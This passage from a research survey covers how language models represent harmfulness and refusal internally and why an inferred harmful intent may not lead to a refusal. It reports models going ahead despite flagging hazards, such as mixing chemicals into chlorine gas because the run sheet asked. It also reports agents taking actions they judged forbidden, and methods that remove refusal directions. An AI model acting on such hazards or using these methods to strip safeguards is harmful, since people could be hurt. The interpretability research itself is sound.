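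Latent Guard shows that a model can register harm in a request and still answer it. But a persuasive argument for a harmful request still contains the request. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A guard built from one kind of harm may therefore miss another, as Das and Fioretto's privacy results also suggest.

### From harm features to refusal features

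If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, something has to connect them. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for this connection in case studies by tracing sparse autoencoder features that activate the refusal direction later in the network. Some of these features represented harmful content, but the case studies did not establish how much of the effect came from them and how much came from refusal features nearer the output.

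Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the harmfulness and refusal signals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose seven categories of harmful request that the models refused more than 80% of the time, and listed the features that most influenced refusal in each category. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists, which the researchers called the refusal features. They called the others harm features, because these appeared only for certain categories, such as violence or drugs.

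They then suppressed the harm features and measured what happened to the refusal features at the formatting tokens:

suppression = (activity before − activity after) / activity before

They also measured how much less likely the reply became to begin with "I", as in "I cannot help". As a control, they suppressed a random set 100 times as large.

| Model | Features suppressed | Fall in refusal-feature activity | Fall in probability of "I" |
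|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm features | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random features | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm features | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random features | 19% | 0.04 |

This is the most direct evidence that harm signals feed refusal signals. About half of the refusal activity remained, so either the refusal features have other inputs or the list of harm features was incomplete. The list was probably incomplete, because Yeo and colleagues searched only among features that pointed in roughly the same direction as refusal. Their search would have missed a feature that represents harm without contributing to refusal. Such a feature could be the one to look for in a model that infers a harmful aim and helps anyway.

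Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a similar account of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for specific dangers, which the model learned from ordinary text, feed a general feature for harmful requests, which formed when Anthropic trained the model as an assistant. In one example, a user asks for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Neither product is alarming by itself, but together they give off toxic gas, so the model has to connect the two to recognise the danger. This is closer to inferred intent than a request about a bomb is, but the user may mean no harm, and the warning against mixing the two products is so common that the model could have learned it as a single fact.

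### Which parts of the network carry the signal

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) follows the two signals through the attention and MLP parts of each layer. It compares 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model its developers made from it.

To measure harmfulness, they trained a linear probe on what each part adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they applied the logit lens to the stream and compared two sets of words:

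E = log Σ exp(z of refusal words) − log Σ exp(z of compliance words)

Here z is the score the lens gives a word. If E rises when a part adds its output, that part has written evidence for refusal into the stream. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average rise on harmless prompts from the average rise on harmful ones, so a part that raises E equally on both scores zero.

In all 36 models, harmfulness was easier to read from the attention outputs than from the MLP outputs, especially in the early layers. In all 18 chat models, the MLPs did more of the selective writing of refusal than attention did, mostly near the end of the network. Chat training mostly connected a harmfulness signal the models already had to refusal. It didn't consistently make harmfulness easier to read, but it increased the MLPs' writing of refusal in every pair. The last quarter of the layers supplied 64% of the positive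 writing in the median chat model, up from 23% in the median base model.

To check that the two ends are connected, the researchers altered attention in earlier layers, which changed the refusal score. They then reset the later MLP outputs to their original values. This undid much more of the effect than resetting the later attention outputs did, so a good part of early attention's influence on refusal passes through the later MLPs.

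Reblitz-Richardson reached a similar conclusion about training by following one model, OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from many stages. The directions for moral content had stabilized by the end of pretraining. Chat training rotated them by about 40°, after which they stopped changing. But the chat model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model, so most of it must have formed after pretraining.

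Researchers disagree about how much attention and MLPs each contribute to refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that MLPs push towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, and that attention creates the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Reblitz-Richardson attributes only 38% of the refusal signal in OLMo to MLPs, and 30% in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo, it takes 67 attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) to account for 80% of the heads' contribution.

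The measures may explain part of this. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* compares directions by cosine, which ignores size, so an MLP whose output points the same way on every prompt but is larger on harmful ones would look unselective. Weng and colleagues rely on the logit lens, which works best near the output, so it could exaggerate the role of late layers.

Findings are more consistent about the order in which the two signals appear. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, harm was detectable in the middle layers in every language, while the change that accompanies refusal grew towards the late layers. The two directions were nearly perpendicular throughout, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Refusal rates still varied by language, so detecting harm did not guarantee a refusal. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 didn't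 guarantee one either, because its effect on refusal words faded before the output.

The refusal signal also appears late in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues could read the harmfulness signal throughout the reasoning, but the models wrote the refusal signal only weakly until the start of the answer, then wrote it much more strongly. This jump also occurred with reasoning turned off. It fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal appears at the formatting tokens, which come just before the answer in an ordinary chat.

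The two signals are also more useful together than separately. Weng and colleagues built a system called Sentinel that measures both signals before the model replies and, depending on the result, may add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. They tested it on eight models, mainly with prompts the models had previously got wrong. The average error rate was 38% with only the harmfulness signal, 35% with only the refusal signal and 30% with both.

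### Tracing a refusal through the prompt

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that tests every position and layer in turn. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* to find where in a prompt a refusal forms. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on "How to make a bomb?" and copied its activations into a run on "How to make a cake?", one token and three neighbouring layers at a time. If the model then refused to explain how to make a cake, the copied activations were enough to cause a refusal.

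Pasting had no effect at the words before "bomb", because the two prompts are identical up to that point and attention doesn't let later tokens affect earlier ones. At "bomb" itself, pasting worked even in the earliest layers, as expected, because replacing a word's vector there is much like changing the word. At the question mark, pasting had hardly any effect in the early layers but the strongest effect of all in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the tokens that followed and partly recovered at the last one.

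Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in 40 pairs of prompts, which they lined up by the position of the harmful word. The further a token was from that word, the deeper the layer at which pasting worked.

The researchers call the peak the onset of refusal, but it may instead reflect harmfulness. In the bomb prompt, the question mark is the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues found activations grouped by harm. Pasting copies everything in an activation, including any harmfulness signal, which would also make the model refuse. The effect at the last token is weaker, possibly because a change there can act only through the remaining layers at that position, whereas a change at the question mark can affect all the later tokens.

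A trace of the bakery message would have no single word to align, because "ex", "won't tell me where", "sister" and "bakery" are spread over three sentences, and none of them would cause a refusal if pasted into a question about a friend. If the model forms a harmfulness signal, it should appear only after the clue about the sister's posts, perhaps at the question mark, and probably in deeper layers than the signal for "bomb".

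### Words or meaning

These studies leave it unclear whether a model refuses because of what the user is asking for or because of a word like "bomb". *Which Words a Model Fears* tests this on eight open models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, by changing words without changing what the user is asking for.

Zhang and colleagues added a single harm-related word, with no role in the request, to the end of 130 prompts that all eight models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a stricter experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers kept only the cases in which the model, in a separate chat, could reliably pick out the inserted word. Refusals still rose by 19 to 33 points, which suggests that the effect is not just a result of the model failing to identify the word as out of place.

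#### A direction for alarming words

They then looked for a common cause inside the models. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each made up of a harm word and a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For every prompt p and pair w, they compared the activations just before the reply:

D(p, w) = h(p with the harm word) − h(p with the neutral word)

The subtraction removes the prompt's contribution and the effect of adding any word at all. Averaging D over all the combinations gives a direction, and different harm words mostly shifted the activation the same way along it. For prompts and words that the researchers left out when computing the direction, the shift was positive in 95% of cases.

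A dose of 1 equals the average shift that a harm word causes. The researchers added the direction to the original prompts and subtracted it from the prompts with an inserted word.

| Intervention | Change in refusals across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Dose of +1.5 on the original prompts | Up by 4 to 39 points |
| Dose of −1.5 on prompts with an inserted harm word | Down by 9 to 28 points |
| Random directions of the same size | At most 2 points |

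Half the dose had a smaller effect with the same sign. A random direction of the same size might disturb the model less, so Zhang and colleagues also scaled up random directions until they changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did. These still had less effect on refusal. The negative dose reversed 41% to 92% of the rise that the inserted word caused, so in most of the models the direction accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it.

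In Qwen3.5-4B, the word's effect on refusal seems to develop well after the model processes it. Activations at the word's position mostly reflect which word it is and barely predict refusal. Late MLPs contribute 73% of the shift that appears just before the reply, while attention directly to the word contributes 1%. This supports Weng and colleagues' view of where refusal comes from.

#### When an added word changes the request

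However, an added word can change what a request means, even if the researchers intend it as noise. In a related test with Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues added the ten words with the strongest effect to harmless prompts. In 98.6% of its refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. The model may therefore have been responding to the request's changed meaning, for example by interpreting a stray slur as an instruction to include it.

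Replacing words avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused and swapped one influential word for a synonym without harmful associations. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. The models also refused harmful requests somewhat less often when the wording was milder. If the requests kept their meaning, as the language models that checked them judged, some of the refusals must have depended on wording.

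Even so, a word's effect depends a good deal on the surrounding text. The researchers ranked 71,583 words by how far each moved the activation along the direction, once using harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse and once using prompts that it almost never refused. The two rankings correlated at only 0.32. "Bomb" was in the 97th percentile of the first and the 70th of the second.

Evidence also suggests that models represent harm independently of wording. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones so similar that a probe limited to surface features scores an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. A probe on the internal state of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention, could still tell them apart.

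Both findings can be true, because a model could represent the meaning of a request and still let its wording influence the reply. That would explain why models in Zhao and colleagues' study refused some harmless requests even though they looked harmless at the last instruction token. Wording can also affect the harmfulness signal. Weng and colleagues found that among harmless prompts containing alarming words, the ones models refused had higher harmfulness scores than the ones they answered, though lower scores than openly harmful requests.

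The bakery message contains no alarming word like "bomb", so a model that reaches its refusal threshold only when such a word is present will answer the message, even if it detects some harm in the user's aim.

### When the harm lies in the intent

Models may also differ in what their refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral judgment in OLMo-3, using 42 pairs of similar requests that the model judged differently. Activations from one request in each pair were patched into the other, but only along a limited number of directions that represent moral content. The table shows how much of the effect of a full patch each limited patch reproduced.

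| Moral directions patched | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

The model's moral judgment drew on more and more of this content, while refusal stopped at about a quarter. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm and little else that the model represents about right and wrong. But with only 42 pairs, the overall difference between judgment and refusal could be due to chance.

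In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while a harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama also refused nine out of ten requests that Reblitz-Richardson classes as harmful because of their intent, while OLMo refused no more than about 17% of them at any level of severity.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that OLMo's weak response is to be expected if its refusal mechanism reacts to harm on the surface. This is the closest any of these studies comes to inferred intent, but it compares two models on a few requests, and the models differ in their training data and much else. It also doesn't show whether OLMo had recognised the intent in the requests it answered.

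Researchers found nearly all of these directions and features with prompts that state the harm outright. Hu and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in a word like "bomb", Yeo and colleagues chose categories that the models already refused reliably, and Zhao and colleagues used straightforward instructions. None of them reports how a request scores on the harmfulness direction when the model has to infer what the user wants.

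The bakery message might score high at the question mark and low at the formatting tokens, like the harmful requests accepted by the models Zhao and colleagues tested. It might also score low at both. That could mean that the model had not inferred the aim, or that these directions don't capture this kind of harm.

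## Why a represented intent might not produce a refusal

A model that answers the bakery message may never have worked out what the user wants, or it may have worked it out without this changing the reply. This can happen in at least five ways. The model names a town in all of them, but its activations should differ from one to another.

| Explanation | The user's aim | The harmfulness signal | What should bring back the refusal |
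|---|---|---|---|
| The intent never forms | Absent at every layer and position | Low | Supplying the intent from a run in which the user states it |
| The model doesn't judge the intent harmful | Present | As low as for a harmless message | As big a push towards harmfulness as a harmless message needs |
| The intent forms too late | Present only in late layers | Low in the layers that refusal depends on | Moving the intent to an earlier layer |
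| The intent is in the wrong place or form | Present early enough, but at another token or along another direction | Low wherever refusal reads it | Moving it to the right token or direction |
| The signal is too weak or something outweighs it | Present in the right place and in time | Higher than for a harmless message, but lower than for requests the model refuses | A smaller push than a harmless message needs |

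The size of the push matters because a strong enough push makes a model refuse any request, even one about baking a cake. The explanations can also combine. For example, a represented intent may be weak because it forms late.

Researchers have hardly tested any of this on harmful intents that a model has to infer. Most of the evidence comes from comparable cases, such as medical emergencies, workplace rules and questions about countries that don't exist.

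### The intent never forms

A model can name the bakery's town without inferring the user's motive, even if it can infer it when someone asks.

*SimpleToM* (2024) shows that a model can infer what a character knows but fail to predict what the character will do. It gives models short stories in which a character lacks some piece of information, then asks whether the character knows it and what the character will do. For example, a shopper who picks up a sealed packet of mouldy food can't see the mould, so she will probably pay for it. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B answered about 88% of the knowledge questions correctly. But larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, still did at least 30% worse at predicting what the character would do than at saying what the character knew.

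Nobody in these stories is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. The only evidence is the models' answers, so a model may have represented the shopper's ignorance and failed to use it. Bin Safi's respelled requests are a stronger hint that a model can fail to make an inference at all, because the models mostly replied with off-topic text.

However, Kwon could read a sender's implied, harmless intent from ordinary runs of six models, with no question to prompt the inference. But a birthday present for someone's mother is an easy clue. The bakery message requires a model to connect the sister's posts with the person who won't give an address, and no one has checked whether models do this without being asked.

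### The model doesn't judge the intent harmful

A model might represent "wants to find an ex who has moved away" much as it represents "wants to find an old classmate". Han and colleagues' smart-glasses test included models like this, which could name the action a user wanted but did not identify anything wrong with it.

Phone agents may have the same problem. At the first step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of Sun and colleagues' harassment tasks but only 5.9% of those that involved spreading false information, a gap similar to Gemini's between harassment and fraud. The agent may not work out the purpose of a post, or it may work it out and find it acceptable. Either would make refusals equally rare, so these figures support both explanations equally.

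A model's written reasoning sometimes shows how it judges a user's intent. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour in written reasoning, has a category called "intent rationalization", in which the model settles on a charitable view of the user and treats it as permission to go ahead. With the bakery message, it might decide that the user probably wants to send a birthday card. The benchmark defines this as motivated reasoning, in which the model picks the innocent reading because it allows the model to help. If that's right, the underlying cause is the pull to help. This can't be checked from the written reasoning alone, since an honest misjudgment would look the same. OpenAI also tells its models to assume the best when the intent is unclear.

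The obvious check is to score the message on a harmfulness direction. A low score would be weak evidence, because some of the probes in *False Sense of Security* missed almost all of HarmBench's openly harmful requests. A low score for the bakery message would be worth interpreting only if the same direction gave a high score to the version in which the user states the aim.

### The intent forms too late

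For an intent to be late, there has to be a deadline. Several studies put it around the middle of the network.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, removed a harmfulness direction from three models at different layers and counted the harmful requests they still refused. Removal reduced refusals most at layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. At these layers, refusals fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two. Removing the direction much earlier or later reduced refusals far less.

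Other methods give similar results. *Tripwire* (2026) maps neurons associated with safety and finds almost none in the early layers. These neurons are most common in layers 12 to 16 of Llama-3.1 and layers 15 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B. In *HARC*, the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12.

An intent that first appeared at layer 25 of Llama would come too late to affect any of this. Biran and colleagues found that when a model answers two-hop questions, a fact can emerge too late for the model to use it. Similarly, in a study from December 2025, a word's harmful reading emerged only after the layer of the refusal direction.

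Nobody has measured at which layer an inferred harmful intent appears. The harmless intents that Kwon studied were readable by about the middle of the network, but the senders had stated them, or nearly had. An intent that the model has to infer could easily take several more layers to appear, and the model would then still have to recognise it as harmful.

Weng and colleagues found that chat models add most of their refusal signal in the last quarter of their layers, so a judgment of harm that forms late might still have some effect on refusal.

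#### Harm that is readable in time

*SafeDepth*, from October 2026, shows that an early signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. It examines versions of Llama-3-8B that save computing time by skipping some layers for some tokens. A probe at layer 16 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946, but 62 of 200 harmful prompts got a harmful answer despite the danger signal at layer 20.

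The researchers then changed whether the model ran or skipped a single later layer while it read the prompt. They counted a change in outcome only when two automated judges agreed on it. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a layer that the model had skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. In another 170 combinations, the model kept refusing, so a single later layer can decide the outcome but rarely does.

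In another test, the researchers restored one skipped layer for all the prompts at once. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt cut harmful answers from 50% to 22%. Restoring layer 23 cut them only to 47%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. This fits a deadline somewhat after the middle layers for an inferred intent to affect refusal. The harm is readable by layer 16, and the next few layers help turn it into a refusal, so an intent that appeared after them might come too late.

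This evidence may have little relevance to ordinary models. On one set of harmful requests, the unmodified Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 8%, while a version that skipped layers did so for 42%. Many of the 62 failures may have happened because the model skipped layers it needed. The model also did not have to infer the purpose of the requests.

### The intent is in the wrong place or form

Refusal takes shape at the formatting tokens after the user's message, so what the model has inferred must reach those tokens to affect it, and some of it may not fit. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that activations at the token just before the reply effectively use between 9 and 15 dimensions in four models, compared with more than 33 at positions inside the text in three of them. A model could represent the user's aim in detail at the word "sister" or at the question mark and carry very little of it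 forward.

Kwon's results count against the simple idea that intent is lost before the last formatting token, because probes trained on that token read harmless intents accurately. Even a narrow channel can carry a clear yes-or-no distinction. However, the intent could be present at that token in a form that the refusal mechanism doesn't use.

Reblitz-Richardson's work suggests that models represent refusal and moral judgment differently. At the token before the reply, the cosine between the refusal and disapproval directions was 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. These low values are weaker evidence than they seem, because so few dimensions are in use that the comparison pairs reached 0.4 or 0.5 by chance, and the test could easily have missed a moderate link. Better evidence comes from removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3, which lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero and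 left its moral judgments almost unchanged.

#### Agents that judge one way and act another

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same split in agents that use software tools. It tested three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on simulated tasks in which one available action broke a stated rule, such as a requirement to get consent. The model judged whether to allow or block the action in one version of each task, and chose what to do next in the other.

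In all 60 test scenarios, Gemma 3 27B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. Mistral Small did this in 35 scenarios and Qwen3-32B in 16.

The models still had the information when they acted. A probe trained on the judging runs also separated forbidden from permitted actions in the acting runs, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88 at the best layer. Chen and colleagues then steered the models with a direction that pushed their verdicts towards "block". That direction had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on the choice of action as a direction fitted to that choice.

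That comparison is a bit unfair, since the researchers built the stronger direction specifically to change actions. Their other test avoids this problem. At the point where the model gives its verdict, they replaced the activation with one from a matching scenario that had a different rule. This shifted the verdict in Gemma and Mistral. But when they kept the written verdict the same, the swap had almost no effect on what any of the three models preferred to do next.

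The scenarios are about following workplace rules, and no user in them has a harmful aim, but they are a good analogy for what could go wrong with the bakery message. A model could make the correct judgment, and state it if asked, but represent it in a form that has little influence on its reply.

#### Detecting things that don't exist

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, June 2026) reported a similar gap for harmless questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B onwards, a probe separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things without error. The model still made up an answer about 70% of the time.

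Information about an invented entity may be able to trigger a refusal even when the direction for detecting the entity has a low cosine with the direction that makes the model decline to answer. In one model the cosine was 0.12, so the two directions were about 83° apart. It was only slightly higher, at 0.20, in Llama 3.2 1B, which declined every question about an invented entity.

You can't tell from the angle between two directions whether a model acts on what it detects, partly because a model can have many directions that detect the same thing. Galeone and colleagues built a second detection direction from Gemma's activations. It worked about as well as the first and was nearly perpendicular to it. Llama may well be using another direction that they didn't find.

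The detection and refusal directions are both based on short lists of words that a cautious or confident answer might start with. "I" counts towards both detection and refusal, and "The" counts against both, so even the small overlap of 0.12 between the directions may come from the words chosen for the lists.

The same team partly closed the gap between detection and refusal by turning the detection direction 15° towards refusal and adding it during the run. Gemma's refusals rose from 40% to 73% for entities with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, such as treaties that never existed. It wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. Adding the direction may matter more than turning it, because in an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unturned direction did nearly as well as the turned one (85% against 90%).

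If researchers found that the model's representation of the bakery user's intent was orthogonal to its representation of refusal, the intent could still affect whether the model refuses. To find out, they would have to change the representation of intent and see whether the reply changed.

### The signal is too weak or something outweighs it

The clearest case of a weak signal comes from Aziz and colleagues, who studied why models refuse fewer harmful requests in some languages than in others. They tested three models in 23 languages. The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 88% in the ten languages with the most text on the web to 44% in the six with the least. In those six languages, the models refused only about 10% of harmless requests, so their refusals were not random.

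A harmfulness direction computed from the ten common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful requests in the rare languages scored lower along this direction, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Adding the direction restored many of the refusals, though it had to be added more strongly for the rarer languages.

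The lower scores and the recovered refusals are both consistent with a weak signal. The recovery alone would be weak evidence, because adding the same direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the lower scores are more informative. But the model still answered a few of the requests however much of the direction the researchers added, so a weak signal can't be the full explanation.

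These requests state their purpose, whatever the language, but an inferred intent could have the same problem. If "won't tell me where" moves the activations only part of the way towards the pattern for a stated threat, a model that learned to refuse stated threats may not refuse this request.

#### Medical hazards

If a danger signal is merely weak, strengthening it should help. Basu and colleagues tried this in March 2026 with their medical messages, where the patients are in danger but don't intend harm. Before that, Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 45.1% of the dangerous messages, while a probe reached an AUROC of 98.2%, though the probe may have partly relied on one doctor's writing style.

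The researchers averaged the model's activations for the hazards it had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and added the difference at layer 23 while the model ran.

| Direction added | Missed hazards it now caught (of 79) | Caught hazards it now missed (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between caught and missed hazards, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The same direction, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

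At strength 1, the real direction corrected five of the missed hazards, while a random direction corrected seven. At strength 10, the real direction helped, but the model still missed three quarters of those hazards.

Basu and colleagues also amplified the 20 sparse autoencoder features most closely linked to hazards, and none of the model's answers changed. This may be because the features were poor. The autoencoder was trained on only these 400 messages, and it used an average of 1,455 features for each token, too many for each to have a clear meaning.

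The medical results don't fit the weak-signal explanation very well, but they don't rule it out. The direction the researchers strengthened had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that best detected hazards, so they may have amplified the wrong direction.

#### Conflicting documents

In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents. Over several turns, they gave the models more and more documents on topics like health and finance, some of them misleading, and then asked for a recommendation. The models often pointed out that the documents disagreed but gave dangerous advice anyway. When people rated the replies, those that acknowledged the conflict were about as likely to contain dangerous advice as those that didn't, with a difference of at most about two percentage points in each of the four main models.

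Yu and colleagues conclude that the models represent the danger but fail when they choose what to recommend. Their evidence from inside the models, published in May, is thin. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B predicted dangerous advice one turn ahead with an accuracy of 0.645, where guessing would give 0.5. The probe was most accurate at layer 0 and became less accurate in deeper layers.

The researchers interpret this decline as evidence that the information fades before it can affect the answer. But at layer 0 the model has barely started processing the text, so a probe that works best there is probably detecting something about the wording, such as which of the study's six scenarios the conversation belongs to. Most of the danger ratings also came from automated judges, and these ratings matched human ratings poorly. None of the users in the scenarios were malicious. The researchers describe the internal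 evidence as correlational.

#### When the instruction wins

Sometimes the danger signal is strong enough for the model to write it down, and the model still goes ahead. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, models flagged the hazard before acting unsafely in 90% of the unsafe episodes on single-turn tasks and 55% of those in a robot simulator. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged it in all but one of its unsafe episodes.

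In their reasoning, the models often cite the instruction as the reason to continue. In the simulator, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that mixing two chemicals would release chlorine gas, mixed them, and then reported: "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out."

The model had already written the warning and could read it before acting, so late recognition of the hazard can't explain why it went ahead. It seems much more likely that the instruction outweighed the warning. The percentages cover only the unsafe episodes, so they don't show how often noticing a hazard makes a model stop. The hazard also comes from the task, and the operator may not intend any harm.

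Galeone and colleagues' work suggests how such a contest might look inside a model. Near the end of the network, Gemma assigned about 99% probability to beginning its answer about Norlandia with "Nor", copied from the question. The part of the activation unrelated to detecting the invented name was typically about 12 times as large as the part that detected it. In the bakery message, the town's name could play the same role, because the lookup gives the model a definite answer to write and a faint suspicion about the user has to compete with it.

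One example in *SafeDepth* shows competing tendencies to refuse and to comply, with neither fully prevailing. The researchers copied a layer-16 activation from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws. The model first said it wasn't capable of providing tutorials, then outlined one.

### When answering is reasonable

The model may also be right not to refuse. In the harmless version of the bakery message, the user says a friend has moved away and invited them to visit, and the model should name the town. The user could be lying about the invitation, so there is still a small chance of harmful intent. But if the model refused whenever there was any such chance, it couldn't help people who are visiting friends.

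Any sensible model therefore needs a threshold for refusing. Suppose it puts the chance of harmful intent at 0.5% for the friend message and 17% for the one about the ex, as in the earlier calculation with invented numbers. If it refuses above 10%, it will answer the first message and refuse the second. If it refuses above 20%, it will answer both, naming the town even though it has inferred the possible intent, recognised the harm and passed the signal on in time.

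Whether 20% is too high depends on the stakes. At 17%, there is one harmful sender for every five honest ones, so answering does more good than harm only if the harm from answering a harmful sender is less than five times the benefit of answering an honest one. The harm from helping someone find a person in hiding could easily exceed that. Without the words "won't tell me where", the odds are 1 to 25, and answering is much easier to defend.

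*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out that when two users send identical text, no model can tell from the text which of them means harm. A limited answer may sometimes be safe for both, however.

Models seem to adjust their refusals to context. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a small exploratory test in which one 1.5-billion-parameter model refused 33% of 24 ambiguous requests when the context was innocent, 62% when there was no context and 71% when the context was harmful.

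Refusal thresholds also seem to differ between models. On one collection in *SafeDepth*, the ordinary Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 8% of harmful requests and refused 22% of harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 52% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Qwen may need more evidence before it refuses.

A reasonable threshold and a signal that is too weak look the same inside the model, because in both cases the harmfulness signal rises but stays below the level at which the model refuses. One way to tell them apart is to check what else the model would refuse if its threshold were low enough to catch the message about the ex. If it would also refuse the user with the invitation, the model needs to get better at distinguishing the two requests, and lowering the threshold won't fix that.

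A model can be changed to give fewer harmful answers and also refuse fewer harmless questions. *SafeDepth* tested a model that skips layers. When the model ran all its layers while reading the prompt, harmful answers on one test fell from 42% to 10%, but refusals of harmless questions on another rose from 12% to 28%. When it also ran all its layers while writing the answer, the figures were 8% and 7%. Moving a threshold normally reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so a change that reduces both must have done something else.

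Uncertainty can justify answering a request, but not when the model represents it as certain that it is about to release chlorine gas. To test whether uncertainty explains the replies to the bakery message, one could make the hints stronger step by step, for example by adding that the ex has changed her number and asked mutual friends to keep her address secret. A model with a reasonable threshold would start refusing before the user said outright that they were looking for someone in hiding. If it kept answering until then, caution about accusing an innocent user would no longer explain its replies.

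## Probing and patching experiments that could locate the failure

Nobody has yet run the experiments that would tell these five explanations apart for inferred harmful intent, so this section proposes them. Researchers have tried most of the methods on other problems. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) is the closest template, because it combined several of them to study a harmless kind of inference.

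### A template: walking to the car wash

A question that circulated online was whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most frontier models answered "walk", which leaves the car at home. To answer correctly, a model has to infer the unstated condition that the car must be there, much as it has to infer the user's aim in the bakery message.

Li and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 100 such scenarios. In one, the condition applies but goes unmentioned. Another changes the scenario so that the condition no longer applies. The other two add a sentence to the original, which either states the condition or says something neutral at about the same length. The researchers then set four tests:

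1. *Knowledge.* A linear probe can tell whether the condition applies, with at least 80% accuracy.
2. *Symmetry.* The probe works about equally well whether or not the condition applies, to within 5 percentage points.
3. *Routing.* The probe's score predicts how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the tempting one, with a correlation of at least 0.30.
4. *Repair.* Copying an activation from the version that states the condition into the version that doesn't raises the log-odds of the right answer by more than 1.

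A model that passes every test except routing has the information but doesn't use it. The repair test also checks specificity by requiring that the same patch shift the log-odds by no more than 1 where the condition doesn't apply. Without this limit, a patch that made the model answer "drive" to everything would count as a repair.

The changed scenarios matter even for ordinary testing. Without the friend's invitation, a bakery experiment couldn't distinguish a model that understood from one that refused everybody. Seven of the 14 models did much better when the condition applied than when it didn't. Llama-4, for example, got 79% right when it applied and 51% when it didn't, so many of its right answers probably came from general caution. Five models scored within nine points on the two kinds of scenario, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did better when the condition didn't apply. Instructions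 such as "list the preconditions first" raised average accuracy by 1 to 4 points where the condition applied and cut it by 42 to 48 points where it didn't.

Li and colleagues probed and patched two open models, both of which passed the symmetry test.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy | 94.5% (layer 27 of 40) | 88.0% (layer 20 of 24) |
| Correlation of probe score with the answer | 0.13 | 0.22 |
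| Shift from the patch where the condition applies | +6.4 | −0.07 |
| Shift from the patch where it doesn't apply | −0.8 | +0.03 |

A shift of 6.4 multiplies the odds of the right answer by roughly 600. The researchers conclude that both models represent the condition, and that GPT-OSS-20B is a clear example of a model that represents it without using it.

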